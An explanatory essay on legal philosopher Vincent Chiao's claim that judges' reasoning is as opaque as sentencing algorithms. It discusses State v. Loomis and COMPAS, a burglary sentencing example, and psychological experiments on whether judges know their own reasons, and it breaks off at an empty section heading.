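# Vincent Chiao on whether human judges are more transparent than sentencing algorithms

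## The objection that sentencing algorithms are opaque

In "Transparency at Sentencing: Are Human Judges More Transparent Than Algorithms?" (2022), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao asks whether courts should keep algorithms out of criminal sentencing because nobody can see how the algorithms reach their results. He answers that this opacity is a weaker objection than it seems, since judges' reasoning is opaque too. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that Chiao thinks algorithms should be compared with courts as they were before adopting the technology, rather than with an ideal that no court has met.

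Chiao is a professor and associate dean at Toronto, with a doctorate in philosophy from Northwestern and a law degree from Harvard, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's profile *Vincent Chiao*. According to his curriculum vitae, he wrote his dissertation on self-knowledge, spent a few months as a prosecutor in Ontario, and in 2018 published an article with the subtitle "the Case for Algorithmic Sentencing". His chapter appeared in *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg and Roberts, 2022), an Oxford University Press collection of thirteen chapters that the publisher calls the first collective work devoted exclusively to the ethics and penal theory of AI at sentencing. Three of the chapters have transparency in their titles.

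### Scores and sentences

This debate involves both risk-assessment tools and sentencing algorithms. A risk-assessment tool produces a score estimating how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. The judge still decides how much weight to give the score and what punishment the crime deserves. A sentencing algorithm is a fixed procedure, usually software, that takes in the facts of a case and recommends or sets the sentence itself. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, considers the purest version, in which software analyses the offender's case and delivers the sentence. An opaque risk score adds one unexplained number to a decision that the judge otherwise explains, whereas an opaque algorithm of Thomsen's kind leaves the whole decision unexplained.

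Risk-assessment tools are in routine use. Ugwudike (2025), in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, lists OASys in the UK, COMPAS in the United States, and two related tools, LSI-R and LS/CMI, across Australia, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. The idea goes back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for factors in prisoners' records that were associated with success or failure on parole. Today judges usually see the score in a pre-sentence report. In the UK, a probation officer writes the report and recommends a sentence. Ugwudike cites official figures showing that when reports proposed immediate custody in 2022, courts imposed it 89 percent of the time. It is hard to say how much of that agreement comes from the score, since the officer and the judge consider the same crime and criminal record.

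Sentencing algorithms are much rarer than risk scores. Since the 1990s, several jurisdictions have built computer systems to help judges pass more uniform sentences, but Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a number of them were not regarded as successful. There have also been first attempts to have algorithms recommend sentences for crimes such as rape and drug possession. Ryberg (2025), in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, places the question of replacing judges altogether in "a not very distant future". Guidance for choosing among AI tools in criminal justice is still being developed. In September 2026, Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, presented three worked examples from an AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation. The objection to opacity has therefore mostly concerned risk scores, and one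 case in particular.

### State v. Loomis

In February 2013, someone fired two rounds from a sawn-off shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Nobody was hurt. According to Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, police found the car Eric Loomis was driving two miles away and arrested him after a short chase. Prosecutors charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

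Loomis's pre-sentence report came with an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine a sentence's severity or whether the offender should go to prison. The prosecution still urged the judge to use them.

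Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences on the two charges, totalling six years in prison and five years of extended supervision after release.

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it calculates the scores or weighs the factors. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, that he had not received an individual sentence because the scores described groups, and that the tool took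 gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin court rejected all three claims in July 2016. On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis could see and dispute the scores, and that he could check the accompanying 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which put his arrests at twelve, and correct any errors. This only partly answers the complaint, because a man who confirms his twelve arrests still doesn't know how much they affected his score, and so can't argue that they should have affected it less. On individual sentencing, the court relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. On gender, the two sides couldn't agree about what COMPAS did because its method was secret. Loomis took gender to be one of the risk factors, while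 the state said the tool only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that either use made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

The approval came with conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge of five things:

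- the owner has kept the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with Loomis's own sentencing, since Judge Horne had named the risk assessment among his grounds for refusing probation. The court upheld the sentence largely because Horne said at a later hearing that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but was uneasy. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject. The Harvard Law Review's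 comment *State v. Loomis* argues that the warnings are unlikely to do much, because they advise scepticism without specifying how much, and most judges are unlikely to understand the tools. Loomis appealed to the US Supreme Court, which did not hear the case.

### Secret, complicated or inexplicable

"Opaque" covers several different troubles. Chesterman separates three sources of opacity, and they call for different cures.

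The problem in *Loomis* was mainly that Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS produced its scores, though people at the company knew. Courts can remedy this by ordering the owner to disclose the method or, as the Harvard Law Review comment prefers, by excluding tools whose owners keep it secret. Excluding them might sacrifice little accuracy. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with just four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

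Disclosing how an algorithm works does not help people who cannot understand the disclosure. Some systems are too complicated for lay people, including most defendants and judges, though specialists can understand them. Courts deal with this in other fields by calling experts, and Chesterman thinks it poses no new problem for the law. Abrahamson's remarks about the oral argument point to complexity as well as secrecy as a source of opacity. The two also compound each other. Because the method was secret, Thompson, the defence expert, could do little more than list what the court did not know. Experts also cost money, and Ugwudike observes that even an open-source tool is of limited use to people without the money and skill to audit it.

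The hardest case is a system that not even its makers can explain. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not account for. Software of this kind learns its own rules from data, so a court that ordered its disclosure would get a mass of numbers that no expert could turn into reasons. Loomis did not raise this problem, and many risk-assessment tools do not have it. Some are ordinary statistical formulas of a type used since the 1990s. Chesterman sees three possible responses to the problem, which are to develop new forms of explanation, to accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or to bar machines from making certain decisions. Doctors often take the second approach when they prescribe drugs that work in trials even though nobody is sure how they work. Chesterman thinks a court's decision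 is different because its legitimacy depends on how the court reached it as well as on whether the result is good.

### Why judges have to give reasons

That view of courts rests on judges' long-standing duty to explain their sentences. In Wisconsin, a judge who passes sentence without explaining the reasoning makes an error that a higher court can correct. The judge must explain how the parts of the sentence serve its aims, such as protecting the public.

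The defendant needs the explanation most immediately, to understand why he is going to prison for six years and not two, and to see what he can dispute. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin discusses *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. The US Supreme Court found a denial of due process because the defendant had had no chance to "deny or explain" the information. A judge who gives reasons extends the same protection to the conclusions he draws from the facts in the file.

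Appeal courts also need reasons. They review what the judge said for mistakes of law, or for facts that don't support the conclusion. The Yale Law Journal's essay *Write On* argues for written sentencing opinions because they show how the judge used discretion and give the higher court something substantive to review. Abrahamson says judges also owe a comprehensible explanation to the public, in whose name the court punishes. If reasons are public, a judge who punishes one race more harshly than another has to find some other justification and defend it openly. This constrains judges, though one with a plausible pretext could still discriminate.

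American law still requires little explanation from judges, and juries give no reasons at all. Federal judges must "state" their reasons, but the US Supreme Court held in *Rita v. United States* (2007) that they need not write a full opinion in every case. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), it accepted a brief explanation for a reduced sentence and observed that a judge's choice of one point within the recommended range often reflects a belief that this is the "right" sentence.

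### The argument in steps

Critics of algorithms at sentencing appeal to opacity constantly, but Ryberg (2022), in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, complains that they seldom work out precisely what the challenge consists of. The transparency objection holds that courts should not use algorithms at sentencing because the people affected cannot know how they reach their results. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

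1. Courts should use a way of reaching sentences only if the people affected can know how it produces its results.
2. The people affected cannot know how an algorithm produces its results.
3. The people affected can know how a judge reaches a sentence, because the judge gives reasons.
4. So courts should leave sentencing to judges and do without algorithms.

Support for premise 1 comes from the purposes of giving reasons. Premise 2 was true of COMPAS in Loomis's case but is not true of algorithms in general, since anyone could work through a published formula with four variables by hand. Premise 2 is easiest to defend for software that nobody can explain.

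Critics usually leave premise 3 unstated. Wisser (2019) is an exception, warning in *Pandora's Algorithmic Black Box* that risk-assessment tools will "cloud our otherwise transparent criminal justice system". The argument needs the premise because somebody or something has to pass sentence, and if judges also fail the test in premise 1, the test gives no reason to prefer them. Chiao denies premise 3.

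The objection is also weaker than it looks, because the reasons a judge gives may differ from the factors that produced the sentence. The Wisconsin court conceded that judges had often relied on intuition to decide questions about treatment and supervision. Its ruling against Loomis also relied on Judge Horne's assurance that the COMPAS scores had made no difference to the sentence. Horne may well have been right, but he was describing his own past reasoning after Loomis had challenged it, and the court had no independent way to check his account.

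## Chiao's argument that algorithms must be compared with real judges

Chiao's reply to the transparency objection rests on two premises. The first is the comparative standard, that we should compare an algorithm with the courts as they now work. The second is that a judge's stated reasons can differ from the actual reasons, the factors that produced the decision. If both are right, an algorithm's opacity is not enough to make a judge the better choice, because the judge is partly opaque too.

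Chiao argues in his 2019 article, *Fairness, Contestability and Transparency*, and again in the 2022 chapter that algorithms must be compared with real judges. The premise about judges' reasons comes from the article, which also draws the conclusion for criminal justice in general. The chapter applies the argument to sentencing.

### Courts as they are

In 2019 Chiao proposed comparing algorithms with the track record of human judgment in existing institutions, or in versions of them that we could realistically expect. He points out that police, prosecutors and judges often make life-changing decisions quickly, with little information and the usual human biases. He first applies this standard to racial fairness. Any method of deciding on bail will pass on some of the bias in earlier arrests, so he asks how much each method adds to existing racial disparity and how accurate it is.

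Chiao's main evidence was a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Their algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the judges did, even when the researchers required the people it detained to have the same racial mix as the people arrested. But comparisons can also favour judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes one in which the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool from the Arnold Foundation, misclassified more people than judges did on their own and wrongly marked more of them as future reoffenders. Van Wingerden and Plesničar object in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what ideal it should move towards.

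Chiao then makes the same comparison for transparency. A judge can tell you why she granted bail in one case and refused it in another, but Chiao thinks it would be naive to assume that the reasons people give in public always match the ones that explain what they did. He cites social psychology, behavioural economics and neuroscience on this gap. He doubts that we understand very well why a judge decided a close case one way rather than the other, especially if we set aside the judge's own account.

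This modest premise doesn't show that judges are as opaque as software. If judges' stated reasons matched their actual ones nine times out of ten, reading the stated reasons would still be a good way to learn why someone went to prison. The strength of the argument depends on how often the stated and actual reasons differ, and finding that out requires experiments.

Stated reasons are still useful to appeal courts even when they aren't the actual ones. Suppose a judge writes that a burglar has three previous convictions when he has one. The higher court can correct the mistake whether or not the convictions actually influenced the decision. Chiao's argument is about what caused the decision, so it doesn't undermine this benefit of giving reasons.

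### What experts could understand

Most people can't explain how an aircraft stays up or how aspirin relieves a headache, yet they rely on both. Chiao concludes that an algorithm can be acceptable even if most people, including most judges and defendants, don't understand it. It must be intelligible in principle, meaning that someone who became an expert in the technology would understand how it works. He thinks this holds even when the stakes are high, since few heart patients could explain the science behind their surgery.

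Some risk-assessment tools easily pass this test. Chiao's example is the Arnold Foundation's tool, which uses regression, a standard statistical method that weights each factor by how well it predicts the outcome. Experts can therefore fully understand the tool, yet it did worse than judges in the study above, so an intelligible tool is not necessarily accurate.

Chiao concedes that neural networks raise a distinct worry. A neural network such as AlphaGo learns its own rules from data. Engineers understand aircraft even if passengers don't, but perhaps nobody understands why a neural network's predictions are reliable. Chiao finds this unsettling, but he also finds it hard to say what the worry is if it isn't just about accuracy. He asks "compared to what?" of this worry, as he does of the other objections.

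### A burglary with three facts

In an invented example, a man with two previous convictions burgles a house while someone is at home, and later pleads guilty. The court uses a published formula that starts at 12 months, adds 4 for each previous conviction, adds 10 if someone was at home and subtracts 6 for a guilty plea. His sentence is 12 + 8 + 10 − 6 = 24 months.

Anyone who can add can use the formula to see how much each fact counted and what would have changed the sentence. The defendant would have got 14 months if the house had been empty, and 30 if he had gone to trial and lost. The formula doesn't show why someone being home adds ten months rather than five, so he would have to ask the people who wrote it.

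Now suppose that a judge also gives him 24 months and writes that burgling an occupied house is serious, that his record counts against him, and that she has given him credit for pleading guilty. Her reasons tell him which facts counted and in which direction. She may also explain why they matter, for instance by describing how frightened the residents were. But two judges could sign the same reasons while weighing the facts very differently:

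| | Start | Two convictions | Someone at home | Guilty plea | Sentence | If the house had been empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | +8 | +10 | −6 | 24 months | 14 months |
| Judge B | 12 | +14 | +2 | −4 | 24 months | 22 months |

The defendant can't tell from the written reasons which judge he had, so he doesn't know whether it is worth disputing the claim that someone was at home. This would be true even if both judges were honest and understood how they reached their decisions. If something they left out also mattered, such as his behavior in court, he would learn even less from the reasons. Judges could put a number on the weight they gave each fact, but little in American law requires them to.

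Then the court replaces the formula with a neural network trained on thousands of past burglary cases. The network takes in the same three facts and two hundred other details from the file, too many for anyone to list its answer to every combination. It returns a sentence of 24 months. The court can publish every number inside the network, but none of them is the weight given to the house being occupied, because the effect of that fact depends on all the others.

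The defendant could still ask someone to run his case again with one fact changed. The network might give 15 months if the house had been empty, for example. He couldn't learn as much from the judge, because she can't decide his case again as if she had never seen it. But the result applies only to his case. An empty house might take two months off the next burglar's sentence, or none at all. He also doesn't learn why the fact matters, or whether a detail nobody thought to change, such as his postcode, mattered more.

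Researchers have automated this kind of test. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe one method, LIME, which makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model may be accurate only for cases close to the one tested, and several contradictory explanations can fit the same network. According to *Justifiability and AI*, critics call such explanations after-the-fact rationalisations. Chiao suspects much the same of the reasons judges give.

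### Who may challenge the weights

Canadian bail law leaves judges free to differ as Judge A and Judge B do. Judges must consider whether the accused is likely to miss court or commit another crime, but the law does not specify how to work this out. In Chiao's example, one decision-maker gives a lot of weight to a long criminal record or a history of missed court dates, while another cares more about whether the accused has a home, a job and people to support him. They may also disagree about how much risk is too much. None of this breaches due process unless a judge does something extreme, such as discriminating by race.

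There is evidence that judges differ in this way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that judges often follow implicit rules, but that these rules vary from judge to judge, so similar cases end differently. It also found many cases in which no rule was adequate because data was missing or wrong, and someone had to use judgment.

An accused person in Canada can correct false information about himself. He can ask a higher court to review a refusal of bail, but only for an error of law, a clearly inappropriate decision or an important change in circumstances. He can't get a review merely because he thinks the judge should have given his job more weight. Chiao infers that a defendant should have the same rights against an algorithm, which would let the defendant contest the data it uses about him but not its design. The Wisconsin court drew a similar line when it let Loomis dispute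 his answers to the COMPAS questions, though he couldn't find out how the tool weighed them.

Chiao wants a specialist regulator to check the design of sentencing algorithms, because lawyers and judges seldom have the statistical training and because individual court cases depend too much on chance to be a good way of keeping a technical instrument reliable. He expects a lot from this arrangement, and writes that it would be disappointing if algorithms turned out to be merely no worse than judges. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reaches a compatible view from the philosophy of explanation. She argues that the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

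But the analogy with bail is weaker than Chiao suggests. A Canadian defendant has no right to make the judge weigh factors in a particular way, but before she decides, he can try to persuade her that his new job matters more than a court date he missed years ago. He can't do this with a formula. If the algorithm only advises the judge, he can still ask her to depart from the score, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing what went into it. Chiao accepts that arguing in court makes sense when a person is using discretion, but he thinks it becomes less valuable once algorithms are much more reliable than people. His case for limiting such argument therefore depends on algorithms being that reliable.

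European law gives people more of a right to an explanation than Chiao would. The EU's data protection regulation includes a right to an explanation of decisions that a machine makes alone, and the EU's Court of Justice has said that its main purpose is to let people contest those decisions. This right would cover a robot judge but not a score that a human judge consults. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends to systems that assist judges. Neither law specifies how detailed an explanation must be or how closely it must match what the software does.

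Metikoš and van Domselaar, two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, ask why anyone should have a right to an explanation, and find that the answer depends on the theory of fair procedure. If the aim is to limit the expense of running courts and the harm from wrong decisions, explanations are worthwhile when they help people catch enough errors. They can catch more when courts adopt a tool widely, because one flaw then affects many defendants, whereas a bad judge affects only the people who come before that judge. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to the result the law entitles them to, even if society would gain from denying it. On that view, a defendant needs an explanation of his own case, since a tool that is accurate on average may still be wrong about him.

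A regulator might serve both aims better than defendants would. Metikoš and van Domselaar themselves discuss the "transparency fallacy", the objection that most defendants and their lawyers couldn't find a flaw in an algorithm even with an explanation of it. But a regulator who tests a tool on ten thousand cases may never notice the one it gets badly wrong, while the defendant in that case has a strong reason to look for the error.

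On the other theories Metikoš and van Domselaar consider, contestation is valuable for its own sake. According to one, people are rational agents who should take part in decisions about their lives, and a court that shuts them out wrongs them even if it gets the sentence right. According to another, the way an authority treats people shows them whether it regards them as equal members of society. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this last view may protect contestation best, because it takes into account whether people can use their rights in practice. Chiao's regulator doesn't ensure that they can, however good it is at finding errors. Chiao also had trouble finding an objection to unintelligible software that isn't just a doubt about its accuracy, and this view provides one.

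### An algorithm that predicts judges

In 2018 Chiao proposed a sentencing algorithm of his own in *Predicting Proportionality*. Most tools predict what offenders will do, but his would predict judges' decisions. In a summary for a talk that year, he described the aim as predicting what a "typical judge" in the jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence, meaning one whose severity fits the crime. He wanted to reduce the arbitrariness and bias that arise when each judge decides this alone.

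The formula in the burglary example is closer to a rival proposal by the legal scholars Bagaric and Wolf, who would write the aggravating and mitigating factors into the software and give each a set weight. Chiao avoids this approach because it assumes that a just sentence is the sum of separate factors. Some philosophers think that a fact can count one way in one case and the opposite way in another. Being the victim's father, for instance, might make an assault worse and a mercy killing more forgivable. Chiao's proposal doesn't depend on whether these philosophers are right. It requires only that some pattern link the facts of cases to the sentences judges impose, and he would find it disturbing if there were none.

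Chiao would make the prediction advisory. Judges would have to watch for what psychologists call "broken leg" cases, in which a rare event makes an otherwise good prediction wrong, as when a man who goes to the cinema every week breaks his leg. Letting judges depart from the prediction also keeps prosecutors from fixing the sentence through their choice of charges. The idea was close to existing practice, since a Canadian firm already offered a database that predicted sentencing ranges from similar decided cases.

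The proposal partly avoids the gap between judges' stated and actual reasons, because a system trained on past sentences learns from what judges did, not what they wrote. For the same reason, it would pick up any hidden factors that influenced them, including race. It also wouldn't necessarily be transparent, since Chiao doesn't commit to a particular kind of algorithm, and a neural network that predicted judges well would be as hard to understand as any other neural network.

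A model trained to predict judges' decisions may make better decisions than the judges themselves. *Man and machine* reports that such a model did better at reducing crime than the judges did in the New York bail research, probably because it learned what judges generally do without the arbitrary day-to-day variation. But bail researchers can check their results against later crimes, whereas no later event shows whether 24 months was the right sentence. In *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, Ryberg (2024) argues that a plausible test of whether algorithms sentence better than judges would need an ethical theory of how to distribute punishment, and that nobody has developed one far enough. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, he also questions whether making judges more uniform is always an improvement. Thomsen defends automated sentencing but objects to training algorithms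 on past sentences.

Chiao has since put more weight on how uncertain proportionality is. Chiao (2025) argues in *Unreasonably hypothetical* that people who agree on the facts and share the same values can still reasonably disagree about a sentence, and that abstract principles can't single out one correct answer. This view fits the 2018 proposal fairly well if the algorithm offers judges a range, which he had already allowed for in 2019, but it makes it harder to claim that the typical judge's sentence is the right one.

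### Should algorithms meet a higher standard?

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that we should sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. They are responding to John Zerilli and colleagues, whose position is close to Chiao's. Zerilli and colleagues think we ask more of algorithms because we overestimate how transparent people are. Psychologists have since tested this explanation, as Young (2022) reports. We accept a person's beliefs and aims as an explanation of what she did without asking how her brain worked, and Zerilli and colleagues say we should accept the same sort of explanation from software.

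Günther and Kasirzadeh first argue that such explanations can leave out what we most need to know. When Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, a faulty sensor had fed a wrong angle to the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply wouldn't help an engineer see that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which was what needed fixing. We can often examine and change the design of software, which we can't do with a brain. We also choose how to build software, so they hold us more responsible for what it does. They therefore think we should by default make algorithms as transparent as we reasonably can, even if that is more than we ask of people. They accept that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can override this default.

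Their second argument concerns networks that can't be explained in terms of beliefs. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a complicated product of the colour values of several pixels, which doesn't correspond to any belief that anyone could put into words. We could describe it approximately, but we couldn't check whether the description was faithful. The only remaining option is to explain how the network is built, which is more than we ask of people.

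The first argument doesn't undermine the comparative standard, because it is a reason to make algorithms clearer, not to prefer judges. If a court kept the burglary formula secret, Günther and Kasirzadeh could rightly insist that it publish the formula, since publishing is easy. The defendant would learn less about the weights from going back to Judge A or Judge B than from the published formula. Günther and Kasirzadeh also assume that algorithms are often easier to examine than brains, which counts against the transparency objection.

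The second argument is harder for Chiao to answer. A judge's reasons may be incomplete, but they give the defendant something to dispute. The network gives him a number and whatever he can learn by running his case again. A fair comparison may well favour real judges on this point. Chiao could accept this disadvantage if the network were much more accurate, but a court should first ask whether it needs a network at all. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models simple enough to understand directly can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop. A court that compared the network only with its present judges would overlook these simpler models.

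## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

Chiao's reply depends on evidence that people's stated reasons are often a poor guide to their actual ones. Zerilli and colleagues gathered much of it in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), where they argue that people can't give us the explanations we find missing from AI either. But few of the studies they cite involve judges, and many test how well people decide, not whether they can explain how they decided.

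### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Zerilli and colleagues list some familiar weaknesses of human judgment. People give recent events more weight than older ones, see correlations that aren't there, and can keep track of only three or four relationships at a time. But people can have these weaknesses and still know their own reasons. A loan officer who turns someone down because of a bad loan she dealt with last week, and says so, is reasoning badly but being transparent about it. To test self-knowledge, researchers have to compare what people say about a decision with what actually happened.

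In their "choice blindness" experiments, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Then, by sleight of hand, they gave each person the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

This shows that a fluent, sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, since people can give one for a photograph they didn't choose. It doesn't prove that people are wrong about their reasons for the choices they do make. How far the finding applies to judges is less clear. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes seconds and has no real consequences, whereas a sentencing judge reads a file, listens to lawyers and has to follow rules about what she may consider.

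### Experiments with judges

Some of the evidence that Zerilli and colleagues cite does concern judges. A 2018 review of research on prejudicial publicity concluded that such publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though most of them try their best to be impartial. A judge who tries but fails to ignore what she read in the newspaper probably doesn't know how much it influenced her.

Zerilli and colleagues also describe judges who decide what outcome would be fair and then search the precedents for a justification. Such a judge may know her actual reason but leave it out. The defendant then learns as little as he would from a judge who doesn't know her own reasons, but only the judge who knows them could fix the problem by being more candid.

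Spamann and Klöhn (2016) report the most direct test in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The legal question was simple. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant from judge to judge. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

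The precedent had no detectable effect. But the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

This is what Chiao's premise predicts, though the experiment was small. Spamann and Klöhn had only about eight judges for each of the four versions of the case, too few to rule out a modest effect of precedent. The result also describes the judges as a group, so we can't tell which of them would have decided differently for the other defendant, or whether those judges knew it and kept quiet.

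A later experiment with more judges didn't find the same bias. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, a preregistered study, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for one side affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did, so it is unclear what determined them. The earlier experiment may have found a bias because war crimes arouse stronger feelings about a defendant than a car accident does, or its result may have been partly due to chance.

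This would be easier to settle if researchers could study other people in place of judges, who are hard to recruit. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) concludes that law students can't replace them, at least in studies of legal reasoning. In the same experiment, 31 federal judges responded strongly to sympathy but not to the law, while 91 students at elite law schools did the opposite. The two groups also wrote different reasons and looked at the documents in different patterns. These differences are a warning against applying general psychology to the courts, though the judges did worse than the students here.

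None of these judges was passing sentence. A sentencing judge usually has more discretion than one deciding an appeal on a point of law, so unstated factors may influence her more. Some of these may be things that nobody records. *Man and machine* gives the examples of a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which may be relevant to risk, and the judge's own tiredness, which isn't. Researchers who have only the court file can't easily tell whether such things influenced a sentence. The evidence so far supports Chiao's modest claim that we shouldn't assume the reasons judges give are complete. It doesn't show how often those reasons are wrong, or whether they are worse than the explanations available for a particular algorithm.

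### Why judges seem easier to understand

Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions, which could explain why algorithms seem much more opaque than judges even if judges are also hard to understand. In experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, they asked online participants to imagine either a human expert or an algorithm making a decision. One group read about estimating whether a defendant would reoffend, another about finding disease in an MRI scan, and a third about choosing whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, people said they understood the human's decision process better than the algorithm's.

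The researchers asked other participants to explain how the human or the algorithm would reach the decision before rating their own understanding. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it. Ratings fell for both, but further for the human, and in some cases the difference disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we project our own way of deciding onto other people. In a second experiment, telling some participants that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending made them more confident that they understood the expert, but not the algorithm. In a third, thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made people less confident that they understood the radiologist. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

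These findings help explain why critics of sentencing algorithms rarely feel the need to argue that judges are transparent. However, the experiments studied observers and didn't compare any judge's reasons with her decisions. People could overestimate how well they understand judges even if every judge understood herself perfectly. The difference also didn't disappear in every case, so people may be partly right that humans are easier to understand.

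Bonezzi and colleagues go further and argue that it may harm society to demand more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from the people they replace. Young replies that a sceptical public would first want clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

### Reasons as promises

The best reply on behalf of judges starts from the premise that people often misreport the causes of their decisions. It comes from philosophical research on "mindshaping", the idea that when we attribute a belief or a reason to ourselves, we are often committing to act on it as well as describing ourselves. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may be wrong about why she did it. But if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to follow her stated reason in later decisions.

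Follow-up work on choice blindness supports this. When researchers later showed people the same two faces, those who had defended the wrong photograph tended to choose it. In another experiment, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about which view they had endorsed. Many accepted the view attributed to them, and the change persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for that view.

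Software that explains another program's decisions doesn't change how that program makes them. Suppose that a network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate program wrongly reports that the network used age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The network will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A judge who wrongly said that she had relied on age might start to do so. Philosophers who make this argument claim only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and they expect this particularly in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another's reasoning.

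They add that an expert's intuitions may come from reasons she once learned and has since forgotten. An experienced judge might be unable to say why a case calls for prison and still be responding to something her training taught her to notice. Defenders of the argument accept that she might equally have absorbed the prejudices of the court where she trained.

Mindshaping makes a judge's reasons more useful to the next defendant than to the current one. If a judge gives a man six years because he seemed arrogant, but cites his record in her written reasons, she may take records more seriously in future, while he still serves six years for seeming arrogant. The experiments are evidence both for mindshaping and for this limit, since the participants who stuck to the wrong photograph were, by design, mistaken about their first choice.

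It is also doubtful that anyone holds judges to their stated reasons the way colleagues hold a manager to hers. Defenders of the mindshaping view argue that people must generally live up to their stated reasons, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. In a sentencing court, such accusations might be rare because nobody compares a judge's decisions across cases. Each defendant sees only their own sentence, and an appeal court sees only the cases that are appealed.

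An experiment could test this on the burglary example. Judge B wrote that burgling an occupied house was serious, but added only two months for it, where Judge A added ten. If giving reasons commits her to them, she should add more next time. Researchers could give a large group of judges the same invented files, ask a random half to write reasons, and then give all of them new files in which the house is sometimes occupied and sometimes empty. If mindshaping occurs, the judges who stressed the occupied house in writing should then give it more weight than similar judges who wrote nothing. Researchers could also check whether a judge's past reasons help predict her real sentences better than her past sentences alone do.

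Researchers have begun to study whether writing reasons changes judicial decisions. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports that lawyers expect it to make judges think more carefully and follow the law more strictly, and that several studies have looked at whether it protects judges from bias. Whether written reasons help predict a judge's later decisions is a slightly different question, since writing them might improve the current decision without making them a reliable guide to later ones.

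### Reasons that make a decision seem fair

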